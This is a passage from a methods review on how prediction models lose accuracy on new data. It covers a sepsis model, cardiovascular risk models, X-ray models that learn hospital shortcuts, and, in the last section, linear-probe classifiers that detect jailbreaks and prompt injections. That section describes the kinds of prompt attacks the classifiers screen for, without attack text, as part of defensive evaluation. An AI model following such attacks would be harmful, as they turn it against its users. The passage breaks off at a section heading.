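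But the same study shows what hospitals would lose if they tested only locally. Testing alone, Michigan would have learned that its AUROC was 0.82, but not that other systems reached 0.90 or that the difference was associated with where sepsis begins. The four teams could make those comparisons because they agreed on one definition and one sensitivity. The Mass General Brigham results show that if each hospital chose its own definition, their AUROCs could differ by 0.09 just from that choice. Local testing also comes late for a hospital still deciding whether to buy a model. And it was important that Michigan's researchers published their 2021 result, because hundreds of other hospitals were using the same model.

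Small hospitals may not have enough cases for an external validation, which usually requires at least 100 to 200. Mass General Brigham includes two small rural hospitals (known as critical access hospitals), which together had 102 cases of Sepsis-3 in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need almost a year to collect 100 cases and almost two years to collect 200. By then the patients or the software might have changed.

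Repeated testing also becomes less reliable once a model is in use. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient with failing organs may meet the definition partly because of the alert. The model's prediction will then look correct whether or not the patient had an infection. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch to version 2. They found no significant change, but all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1. Testing the model during a silent period avoids this problem, but is only possible before deployment.

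Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model from Duke University, fits Youssef and colleagues' argument less well. Duke built it for its own emergency department, where it updates each patient's risk score every hour. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later test at Summa Health, a community health system, using 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments. Another review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, rates the model's performance across health systems as strong but describes such results as still uncommon. External testing can therefore show that a sepsis model performs well in a new setting.

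Youssef and colleagues could fairly reply that Summa's test was a local validation, in a place that might use the model, and that it would still have to be repeated there. Other community hospitals can still learn from the result, especially if their patients and emergency departments are similar to Summa's. It is weaker evidence of how Sepsis Watch would perform on inpatient wards, because all four sites were emergency departments, where sepsis seems easiest to predict. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC of Epic's version 2 for predicting sepsis over the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

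## Cardiovascular risk models on new patients

Finding out how much performance usually drops on new patients requires studying many models, rather than a single product such as the Epic Sepsis Model. Cardiology has well over a thousand, and doctors use some of them for everyday decisions. For example, guidelines recommend statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 7.5% according to formulas called the pooled cohort equations. After researchers found that these equations overestimated risk in several populations, some critics wanted doctors to ignore predicted risk and prescribe whatever had worked best on average in trials. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the final report of a project at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, uses this dispute to illustrate the danger of relying on an inaccurate model.

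The Tufts team keeps a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015. The team first collected other researchers' published tests of these models, then ran its own.

### How large the drop usually is

Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, found 2,030 published external validations of the registry's models. One version of EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, had 94, while 807 models (58%) had none.

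To compare models, the team measured how much of its discrimination each one lost. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, they counted only the part above 0.5:

$$\text{percent change} = \frac{(\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} - 0.5) - (\text{AUROC}_{\text{development}} - 0.5)}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{development}} - 0.5} \times 100$$

Measured as the distance above 0.5, the score for random guessing, the sepsis model's performance fell by at least 50%, from 0.76 at the bottom of Epic's reported range to 0.63 at Michigan. For the cardiovascular models, the median change was −11.1%, and the middle half of the results lay between −32.4% and +2.7%.

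Wessler and colleagues report that 81% of validations gave a lower AUROC than the development data, but their own counts suggest 69%. Only 1,147 validations had an AUROC for both the development data and the new patients. It was lower for the new patients in 795 of them and the same or higher in 352. The 81% seems to come from dividing the 352 by all 1,846 validations in the analysis and counting the rest as drops, including about 700 that didn't have both AUROCs to compare.

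The size of the drop depended on how much the new patients resembled the original ones. Two clinicians compared each pair of populations on place of recruitment, eligibility criteria, treatment, dates, and length of follow-up. They called a population closely related if it was a separate part of the development dataset, such as a later period or another hospital. They called a population from a different dataset related if it had no clinically important differences, and distantly related if it had any.

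| New population | Validations | Median AUROC | Median change | Middle half of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | 0.78 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% |
| Related | 862 | 0.75 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% |
| Distantly related | 717 | 0.70 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% |

These median changes would lower an AUROC of 0.77 at development to 0.76, 0.75 and 0.72 on new patients. Differences between patient groups can look minor and still affect a model's performance. One model that predicts death after a heart attack was developed in a trial where every patient received clot-dissolving drugs. Its AUROC fell by 24% in another trial of heart attack patients. Fewer than half of those patients had received such drugs, and some had joined the trial only after leaving the hospital.

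Careless development also seems to contribute to the drop. The Tufts team rated the 556 models in its analysis on a six-item checklist that covered, for example, whether the developers had enough events for the number of predictors and whether they had corrected for overfitting. The 20 models with a low risk of bias had a median change of −0.9%, compared with −12% for those with a high risk, and the gap remained after the team adjusted for relatedness and other factors. Twenty models is a small group, but the result suggests that developers could avoid much of the usual drop by taking more care.

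Results for a single model also vary widely around the median. The AUROC of the most tested version of EuroSCORE ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. CHADS2, a stroke risk score for people with an irregular heartbeat, had an AUROC of 0.82 at development and a median of 0.65 in 37 later tests. Some of this variation is due to chance, because the median validation included only 68 patients who had the event, fewer than the 100 to 200 that the rule of thumb requires. With 68 events, an AUROC of 0.73 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07.

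### Separating case mix from model error

Published AUROCs do not show why a model did worse on new patients, so Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) also used individual patient records in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*. They took the records from publicly available clinical trials and applied the published formulas unchanged. They could test only 104 of 674 candidate models, mostly because the trials had not recorded the variables that the other models needed. Some models were tested on more than one trial, bringing the total to 158 tests.

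The median AUROC was 0.76 at development and 0.64 on the trial patients. The median change was −49%, a far larger loss than in the published validations. One likely reason is that strict entry criteria make trial patients more alike than patients in ordinary practice.

The AUROC falls when patients' risks are more alike, even if every predicted risk is accurate. Suppose a model divides 200 patients into two equal groups with predicted heart attack risks of 5% and 40%, and 5 patients in the first group and 40 in the second have heart attacks. The AUROC compares each patient who had a heart attack with each patient who did not, which gives 45 × 155 = 6,975 pairs. In 3,800 pairs, the patient who had the heart attack had the higher predicted risk. In another 2,875, both patients had the same predicted risk, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (3,800 + 1,437.5) / 6,975, or 0.75.

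At a second hospital, the same model predicts a 15% risk for 100 patients and a 30% risk for another 100, and its predictions are again exactly right. This hospital also has 45 heart attacks, but the AUROC is only 0.61. More of the heart attacks occur in the lower-risk group than at the first hospital, as expected if that group's risk is 15%. If all patients had the same predicted risk, the AUROC would be 0.5.

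Gulati and colleagues used this fact to adjust for case mix. They used each model's predictions for the trial patients, but not the patients' actual outcomes, to calculate the AUROC the model would have if all the predictions were right. This model-based AUROC is 0.61 at the imaginary second hospital. If the observed AUROC there were 0.56, then 0.14 of the total drop of 0.19 would be due to case mix. The other 0.05 would be due to model error, because the predictors are related to heart attacks differently at this hospital than in the model.

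In the trials, the median model-based AUROC was 0.68. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 therefore reflects case mix, and the drop from 0.68 to 0.64 reflects model error. By these medians, case mix accounts for about two thirds of the total drop, but Gulati and colleagues put its share at about half. The medians cannot show which split is right because they come from partly different sets of tests. The 0.76 covers only models whose developers reported an AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues cite the same study but attribute only about a third of the drop to more uniform patients. They seem to have mistaken the drop from 0.68 to 0.64 for the effect of case mix.

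The share of the drop explained by case mix also varied by disease. For models of patients with heart attacks or unstable angina, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, but the model-based AUROC was 0.71, so case mix accounts for nearly all of the drop. Their predicted probabilities were still inaccurate, with a typical error of about 40% of the outcome rate. Even after adjusting for case mix, models lost more discrimination in distantly related populations, where the median loss relative to the model-based AUROC was 33%, compared with 11% in related populations.

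The method suits regression models because they are fitted so that their probabilities match the development data. A guard model's scores may not be accurate probabilities even on its development data, in which case the calculation would not separate the effects of case mix from those of poor calibration.

### Repairing a model

A hospital can do little about a low AUROC caused by case mix except find better predictors. It can often correct model error, and the easiest corrections are to calibration. In the 132 tests where Gulati and colleagues could assess calibration, the median calibration slope was 0.64, so the predictions were usually too extreme. The typical gap between predicted and observed risk was about half the outcome rate. If 10% of patients died, for example, the predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

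They tried three repairs, each more thorough than the last. The simplest changes only the model's intercept, the constant that it adds to every patient's log-odds:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

Here logit(p) is the log-odds. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, and the statistician chooses *a* so that the predicted number of events matches the observed number.

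The next repair also changes the slope:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})$$

The regression that estimates the calibration slope on the new patients gives both numbers, and *b* is the slope. If *b* is below 1, the correction moves extreme predictions closer together.

The most thorough repair is to refit the model, which means keeping its predictors but estimating all their weights again from the new patients.

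Suppose a model predicts whether heart failure patients will return to the hospital within a year. A new hospital tests it on 300 patients, 100 in each of three risk groups:

| Group | Original prediction | Intercept changed | Intercept and slope changed | Patients who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 2% | 10% | 10 |
| Middle | 50% | 17% | 25% | 25 |
| High | 90% | 65% | 50% | 50 |
| Predicted total | 150 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

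The original model predicts 150 returns, but only 85 patients come back. Changing the intercept (*a* = −1.56) corrects the total but leaves the predictions too spread out, with the low group now far too low and the high group still too high. Changing both the intercept and the slope (*a* = −1.10, *b* = 0.5) corrects all three groups. For example, the original model gives a patient in the high group odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, and adding −1.10 gives 0, which is a probability of 50%.

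The AUROC is 0.72 in all three versions because neither correction changes how patients rank by predicted risk, as long as *b* is positive. Refitting can change the ranking. If kidney function matters more at the new hospital and age matters less, a younger patient with failing kidneys may rank above an older one with healthy kidneys. But refitting needs more data than either correction because it estimates a weight for every predictor instead of just one or two numbers.

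In the trials, changing the intercept reduced the average calibration error by a median of 56%, compared with 93% for changing both the intercept and the slope, and 94% for refitting the model. Gulati and colleagues appear to have tested the updated models on the same patients they used to update them, so these figures are probably too favourable, especially for refitting.

### When a model does more harm than good

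A smaller calibration error does not necessarily lead to better decisions. To measure the effect on decisions, the Tufts team used net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients, TP (true positives) the number flagged who have the event, and FP (false positives) the number flagged who do not. The threshold *t* is the risk at which a doctor would start treatment, and it reflects how bad the doctor considers an unnecessary treatment. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments to treat one patient who needs it, so each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive (0.1/0.9).

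Without the model, the doctor could treat everyone or no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. If a model's net benefit is lower than that of the better policy, using the model does more harm than good.

The hospital in the example could offer home visits to heart failure patients whose risk of returning is at least 40%. At that threshold, the original model flags the middle and high groups, 200 patients of whom 75 return. Its net benefit is 75/300 − 125/300 × 0.4/0.6, or −0.028, so the hospital would do better to visit no one. After either correction, the model flags only the high group, and the net benefit rises to 0.056.

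At a threshold of 55%, the model has a net benefit of −0.037 if only the intercept is corrected, because it still gives the high group a risk of 65% when only half of its members return. If the slope is corrected too, the model flags no one and its net benefit is zero.

Gulati and colleagues calculated net benefit at thresholds from half the outcome rate to twice the outcome rate. The table shows the share of the 132 tests in which the model did more harm than good:

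| Version of the model | At half the outcome rate | At the outcome rate | At twice the outcome rate | Anywhere in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Intercept changed | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Intercept and slope changed | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| Refitted | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

The models did best when the treatment threshold equaled the outcome rate, because that is where treating everyone or no one does worst. If 10% of patients have the event and the threshold is 10%, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1/0.9 = 0, the same as treating no one. A model with modest discrimination can beat that. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone already has a positive net benefit, and a model can improve on it only by correctly identifying patients whose risk is very low.

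The 91% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every model that did worse than the better simple policy at any threshold in the range, however small the shortfall, while a hospital would normally use one threshold. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be too pessimistic. The results for single thresholds are more informative. At thresholds well away from the outcome rate, unadjusted models still did harm about half the time. Recalibrating both the intercept and the slope reduced that to about a fifth of the time.

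Of the original models with an AUROC above 0.7 on the new patients, 65% still did harm somewhere in the range, compared with 97% of those below 0.7.

### Predicting performance at the next hospital

A hospital considering a model wants to know how it will perform there, and the average of past results does not answer that. Meta-analysts assume that each site has its own true AUROC, and that these vary around an average with a standard deviation called τ (tau). If SE is the standard error of the estimated average, there are two intervals to calculate:

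$$\text{95\% confidence interval for the average} = \text{average} \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

$$\text{95\% prediction interval for a new site} = \text{average} \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{SE^2 + \tau^2}$$

As the number of sites grows, SE and the width of the confidence interval shrink toward zero. The prediction interval still extends at least about 1.96τ on either side of the pooled estimate, because τ measures real differences between sites.

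Wang and colleagues built a covid-19 model in China to predict death in hospital from age and a history of hypertension or heart disease. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) calculated the model's AUROC in each of 24 cohorts and pooled the results. The average was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.80. The prediction interval was much wider, at 0.63 to 0.87, so the model's discrimination in a new hospital could be anywhere from weak to good.

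The model's calibration slope averaged 0.50, with a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66. The whole interval is below 1, so the predictions would almost certainly be too extreme at a new hospital, and halving the log-odds would probably help even before the hospital had any data. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is much less predictable. It could be well below or well above 1, so the hospital would need its own data to know whether to raise or lower the intercept.

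Developing a model at many hospitals does not solve this problem. The 4C Mortality Score was developed at 260 UK hospitals, and its AUROC had a narrower prediction interval, 0.72 to 0.86. But the interval for its ratio of observed to expected deaths ran from 0.21 to 2.39. De Jong and colleagues recommend updating the intercept and slope of both models before routine use.

Few models have enough external tests to estimate τ, the standard deviation of a model's true AUROC across sites. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, therefore estimated it for cardiovascular models as a group, using 1,603 validations of 469 models from the Tufts registry. They found an average τ of 0.055 after allowing for chance variation in small samples. Even with a τ of 0.05, the prediction interval for a new site extends at least 0.1 either way,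 however many validations researchers have already done. If a model's AUROC averages 0.70, its expected range at the next hospital is 0.60 to 0.80.

The preprint *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024) gives the example of CRUSADE, a model of bleeding risk in heart patients. The model's first external validation found an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. Only two of the next eight results fell inside that interval. The average of all nine was 0.69, and the prediction interval ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89, which is very good.

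Standard methods cannot show how much a model's performance might vary after its first validation, because they estimate τ from the differences between the model's own validations and treat it as zero when there is only one. They need about five validations to give realistic intervals, but of the 469 models, only 15% had five or more and 51% had just one. Van Leeuwen and colleagues propose starting from the typical τ of the whole registry and pulling each model's average toward 0.73, the average for all the models. A rough calculation of this kind for CRUSADE gives an interval of 0.64 to 0.92 after the first validation, wide enough to include the later average of 0.69. When van Leeuwen and colleagues hid one result at a time and predicted it from the others, intervals based on the registry's τ contained the hidden result nearly 95% of the time, even with only one earlier validation.

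They call the remaining uncertainty irreducible and conclude that hospitals should monitor a model's discrimination after they start using it. The uncertainty is irreducible if a hospital knows only the past AUROCs. The method treats the next site as a random draw from the same mix as the earlier ones, but Wessler and colleagues found smaller losses where the new patients resembled those in the development data. A hospital that knows it is similar to the development sites could reasonably expect a result in the upper part of the interval. But judging that similarity required experienced clinicians and often depended on details such as the years in which patients had enrolled.

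## X-ray models that learned which hospital an image came from

Clinicians can compare two groups of patients on paper, but a model that reads images may respond to differences between the groups that nobody has noticed. A chest X-ray shows the lungs and also carries traces of the scanner, its settings and the software that stored the file. If those traces correlate with a disease in the training data, a neural network can use them to predict the disease without detecting any sign of it in the lungs.

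Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as real-world use. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) includes spurious correlations and confounders among the other names for the problem.

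### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from US hospitals and tested them on X-rays from the same hospitals and from others. They had 158,323 images from three systems:

| Hospital system | X-rays | Mean age of patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
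|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 50 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's rate is so high partly because of its patients. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labeling also differed. Labels came from radiologists' written reports, and the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

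The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They put 20% of the patients at each of these hospitals aside for testing, so no patient appeared in both training and test data, and used the Indiana images only as an external test. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
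| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network's AUROC was 0.802 on images from its own hospital and 0.717 on NIH images. The NIH network's AUROC was 0.750 on its own hospital's images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai's. Neither network did significantly worse on Indiana's images, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the AUROCs there have margins of error of 0.07 to 0.08.

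The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when each set was scored separately. Pooling the images does not make either hospital's X-rays easier to read, so the higher pooled AUROC must come from comparisons between images from different hospitals.

### How recognizing the hospital raises the AUROC

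Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 X-rays, with pneumonia in 300 of A's and 10 of B's. A model recognizes the hospital and ignores the lungs. It gives every image from A a 30% probability of pneumonia and every image from B a 1% probability.

The pool contains 310 X-rays with pneumonia and 1,690 without, which makes 523,900 pairs. In 297,000 of them, the image with pneumonia comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 219,900, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The model is wrong only in the remaining 7,000 pairs, where the hospitals are reversed. The AUROC is therefore (297,000 + 109,950) / 523,900, or 0.78.

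Within either hospital, the AUROC is 0.5, because every image there gets the same score. The model is also perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, so a calibration check on the pooled data would not reveal the problem. If a better model ranked patients within each hospital with an AUROC of 0.75 and still scored every image from A higher than every image from B, its pooled AUROC would be 0.88.

Zech and colleagues also ranked their real pooled test images using only each hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUROC of 0.861. By a rough calculation, in about three quarters of the pairs in that test set, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the image without it is from NIH. If the network trained on both hospitals ranked all of those pairs correctly, and did no better within each hospital than the table shows, its pooled AUROC would be about 0.93, which is what the researchers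 measured.

A high pooled AUROC does not prove that a network uses a shortcut. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.862 on the pooled data, higher than at either hospital alone, and it could not have learned NIH's pneumonia rate. It may have given Mount Sinai's patients higher scores because they were sicker.

### Making the pneumonia rates unequal on purpose

The researchers first tested whether a network could recognize which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The researchers also divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping the corners would not have solved the problem.

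They then tested whether networks use this information to predict pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every group. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC on pooled images | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
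| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When NIH and Mount Sinai had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as on the pooled images. When the rates differed, the pooled AUROC rose whichever hospital had the higher rate, so Mount Sinai's sicker patients cannot explain the increase. The networks must have learned which hospital had more disease.

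The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse elsewhere is weaker. All four networks trained on unequal pneumonia rates had lower AUROCs at Indiana than the network trained on equal rates, but the confidence intervals overlap because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC at Indiana, 0.815. Combining the hospitals' data may well have improved that network, but its internal AUROC of 0.931 greatly overstated how well it would do at a new hospital.

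### The hip-fracture test

A shortcut can also arise within one health system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai and tested it on 5,970 X-rays of other patients there. It detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Models built from the same images could identify the scanner model almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and predict whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79).

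To find out what the fracture model relied on, the researchers left it unchanged and altered the test set. They kept all 207 test images with fractures and chose a similar number without fractures. In the matched versions of the test set, they paired each fracture image with the remaining non-fracture image most similar to it on a list of recorded variables. After matching, those variables no longer helped to predict which patients had fractures.

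| How the researchers chose the non-fracture images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on these and on hospital process variables | 0.52 |

The hospital process variables included the scanner's model and manufacturer and the priority of the order. Once the researchers matched on all the variables, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Hospital process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the AUROC.

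Some of the decline comes from case mix, since matching makes patients more alike. But a model that could detect fractures would still have ranked many of the matched patients correctly. This makes the test more direct than comparing hospitals, where patients, scanners and labels all change together.

The result applies to this model and not to fracture detection in general. The training set had only 572 images with fractures, and the researchers shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels. They then reduced each one to ten summary numbers, and the model of scanner used was the best predictor of eight of them. A classifier with those inputs was unlikely to detect a fine crack in a bone. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip-fracture model from Adelaide, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model's developers had more fracture images and better labels, cropped each X-ray to the hip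 joint, and kept it at high resolution. However, the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding.

### Why a random split does not expose a shortcut

A random split can reveal overfitting, but it can't reveal that a model relies on a shortcut such as recognizing the hospital. If a developer pools images from several hospitals and splits them at random, every hospital appears in both halves, with the same scanners and disease rates, so a shortcut that works in the training half will also work in the test half. Text classifiers trained on pooled datasets can have the same problem if they learn to recognize which dataset a text came from.

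Adding data or repeating the split more times does not correct a split made at the wrong level. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that repeating such a split gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. To estimate how a model will perform at a new hospital, developers have to hold out whole hospitals, as in internal-external cross-validation.

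Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared two ways of estimating performance on a new source, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set one source aside and estimated performance from the other four, once with random folds and once by leaving out one source at a time. Then they trained on all four and compared the estimates with the actual AUROC on the fifth. Averaged over the diagnoses, random folds overestimated the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the type of model. Leaving out whole sources gave average errors of 0.03 or less. Individual estimates could still be far off, because each was based on only four sources. For one of the neural networks, the typical error was 0.14, only slightly better than the 0.16 for random folds.

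Developers without a second hospital's data can still look for some shortcuts. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, randomly shuffled the pixels of each X-ray, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. They did the same with scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and the text of discharge notes. Models trained and tested on shuffled data should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but the average was 0.73. On other hospitals' shuffled data, it was 0.52, so most of what these models had learned was local. The researchers subtracted the excess to predict performance elsewhere:

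$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{predicted}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{internal}} - (\text{AUROC}_{\text{shuffled}} - 0.5)$$

The average AUROC was 0.87 on internal data and 0.68 on outside data, where the method had predicted 0.64. But the method can be badly wrong in single cases. For one set of heart recordings, it predicted 0.52 and the actual result was 0.70. It also misses any shortcut that shuffling destroys, such as one that depends on the shape of an object in the image.

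Ong Ly and colleagues also found that pooling training data from different hospitals does not reliably remove shortcuts. A model trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital had an AUROC of 0.73 at Stanford. After they added the NIH images to its training data, its AUROC at Stanford fell to 0.69, although its internal AUROC was 0.85.

When researchers balance disease rates across hospitals before training, as Zech and colleagues did in one of their five groups, recognizing the hospital no longer helps the model predict disease. Other researchers try to remove information about the hospital from the model's internal features. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites a study of lung cancer images in which this raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) at unseen hospitals from 81.6% to 83.8%. The review warns that such methods can also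 remove useful information, because scanner and disease are often related.

### When a local signal is useful

Some researchers think a model should be allowed to use local signals. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a model that helps hospital A prevent outbreaks of a contagious infection but fails at hospital B, which has no program to control antibiotic use. They see no reason for hospital A to stop using it, because information about local practice is often highly predictive and the model works where its users need it.

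This argument does not justify the shortcut in Zech's pooled data, because recognizing the hospital cannot help a model rank patients within that hospital. Recognizing the department can help, because pneumonia rates differ between departments. At Mount Sinai, 41% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 33% of those from the emergency department, and a network told the two apart without a single error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department stored its images with the colors inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. If the hospital replaced those scanners or moved them between departments, the signal could disappear or mislead the model. Futoma and colleagues accept this risk and want hospitals to find out what their models rely on, monitor the models, and update them when local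 practice changes.

The defense is also weaker when a doctor combines the model's score with other information. Badgeley and colleagues consider it harmless for a fully automated system to use patient and hospital variables, but a radiologist may treat the image score as independent evidence. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the score already reflects the fall. A radiologist who then adjusts for the fall will multiply the odds by nine instead of three. In the researchers' simulation, combining the image score and patient data as if they were independent reduced discrimination only slightly, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.86 for a model that used both together. But the AUROC would not show how exaggerated the probabilities had become.

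Local signals can be dangerous when they reflect treatment. Futoma and colleagues mention data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without, because they received more intensive care. A hospital that classified these patients as low-risk might withhold the care that had lowered their death rate.

Even an external test can miss a shortcut of this kind. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes, yet miss the collapse in patients who have not yet been treated. To catch this shortcut, researchers would need to test the model on X-rays taken before treatment. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar problem in covid-19 models. Many developers took positive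 and negative X-rays from separate datasets, and some of the resulting shortcuts also worked on outside data.

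## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on datasets they never saw

A prompt attack is text meant to make a language model break its safety rules or work against its user. It can be a jailbreak, which the user writes, or a prompt injection, which someone plants in an email, web page or other document that the model will read. Developers of prompt-attack classifiers often take positive cases from some datasets and negative cases from others, as the covid-19 researchers did, so a classifier can score well just by recognizing which dataset a case came from.

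*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security vendor Zenity, measures how much ordinary tests overstate classifier performance. It uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, attempts to get a password out of a chatbot, and harmless texts such as everyday instructions and emails from the energy company Enron. For most tests, Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17.

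The classifiers screen the text going into a language model, not its answers. They use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Fomin ran each sample through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and took the 4,096 activations in its last layer at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression then used these to estimate the probability that the sample was malicious. Researchers call such a classifier a linear probe.

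### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin first tested the probe by internal validation, with five-fold cross-validation on the pooled data and with the official test splits that six of the datasets provide. The next test was leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), which works as follows:

1. Set one dataset aside, such as the Enron emails.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
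4. Put that dataset back, set aside the next one, and repeat until each has been the test set once.

In symbols, the result for dataset *i* is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}, D_i)$$

where the classifier *f* has learned from every dataset except *D<sub>i</sub>*. With 17 datasets, this produces 17 classifiers. A developer would deploy none of them, but an eighteenth trained on all the data. LODO therefore evaluates a way of building classifiers, not a finished classifier.

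Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing is the same method as internal-external cross-validation, which the ISARIC 4C developers used with regions of the UK. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives a larger example, a heart failure study with 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England. Leinonen and colleagues cite an earlier team that had already used the name LODO for classifiers of heart recordings.

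In LODO, unlike in true external validation, the developer still chooses the datasets. Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on patients Epic had no part in selecting. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* adds that developers usually run this kind of cross-validation right after building a model, so no one independent checks their work. According to *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, the method also cannot guarantee that a model will work in settings the data do not represent.

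A developer can also tune a classifier to the LODO score. When Fomin repeated the experiment with three other language models, he chose the layer by LODO accuracy, which probably makes those results slightly too good. To avoid this, a developer could choose the layer by a second round of LODO within the training datasets. Another option is to fix the test datasets in advance. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes classifiers trained on three public datasets and tested on entirely different ones, although the researchers still choose both the training and test datasets.

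### How far performance fell

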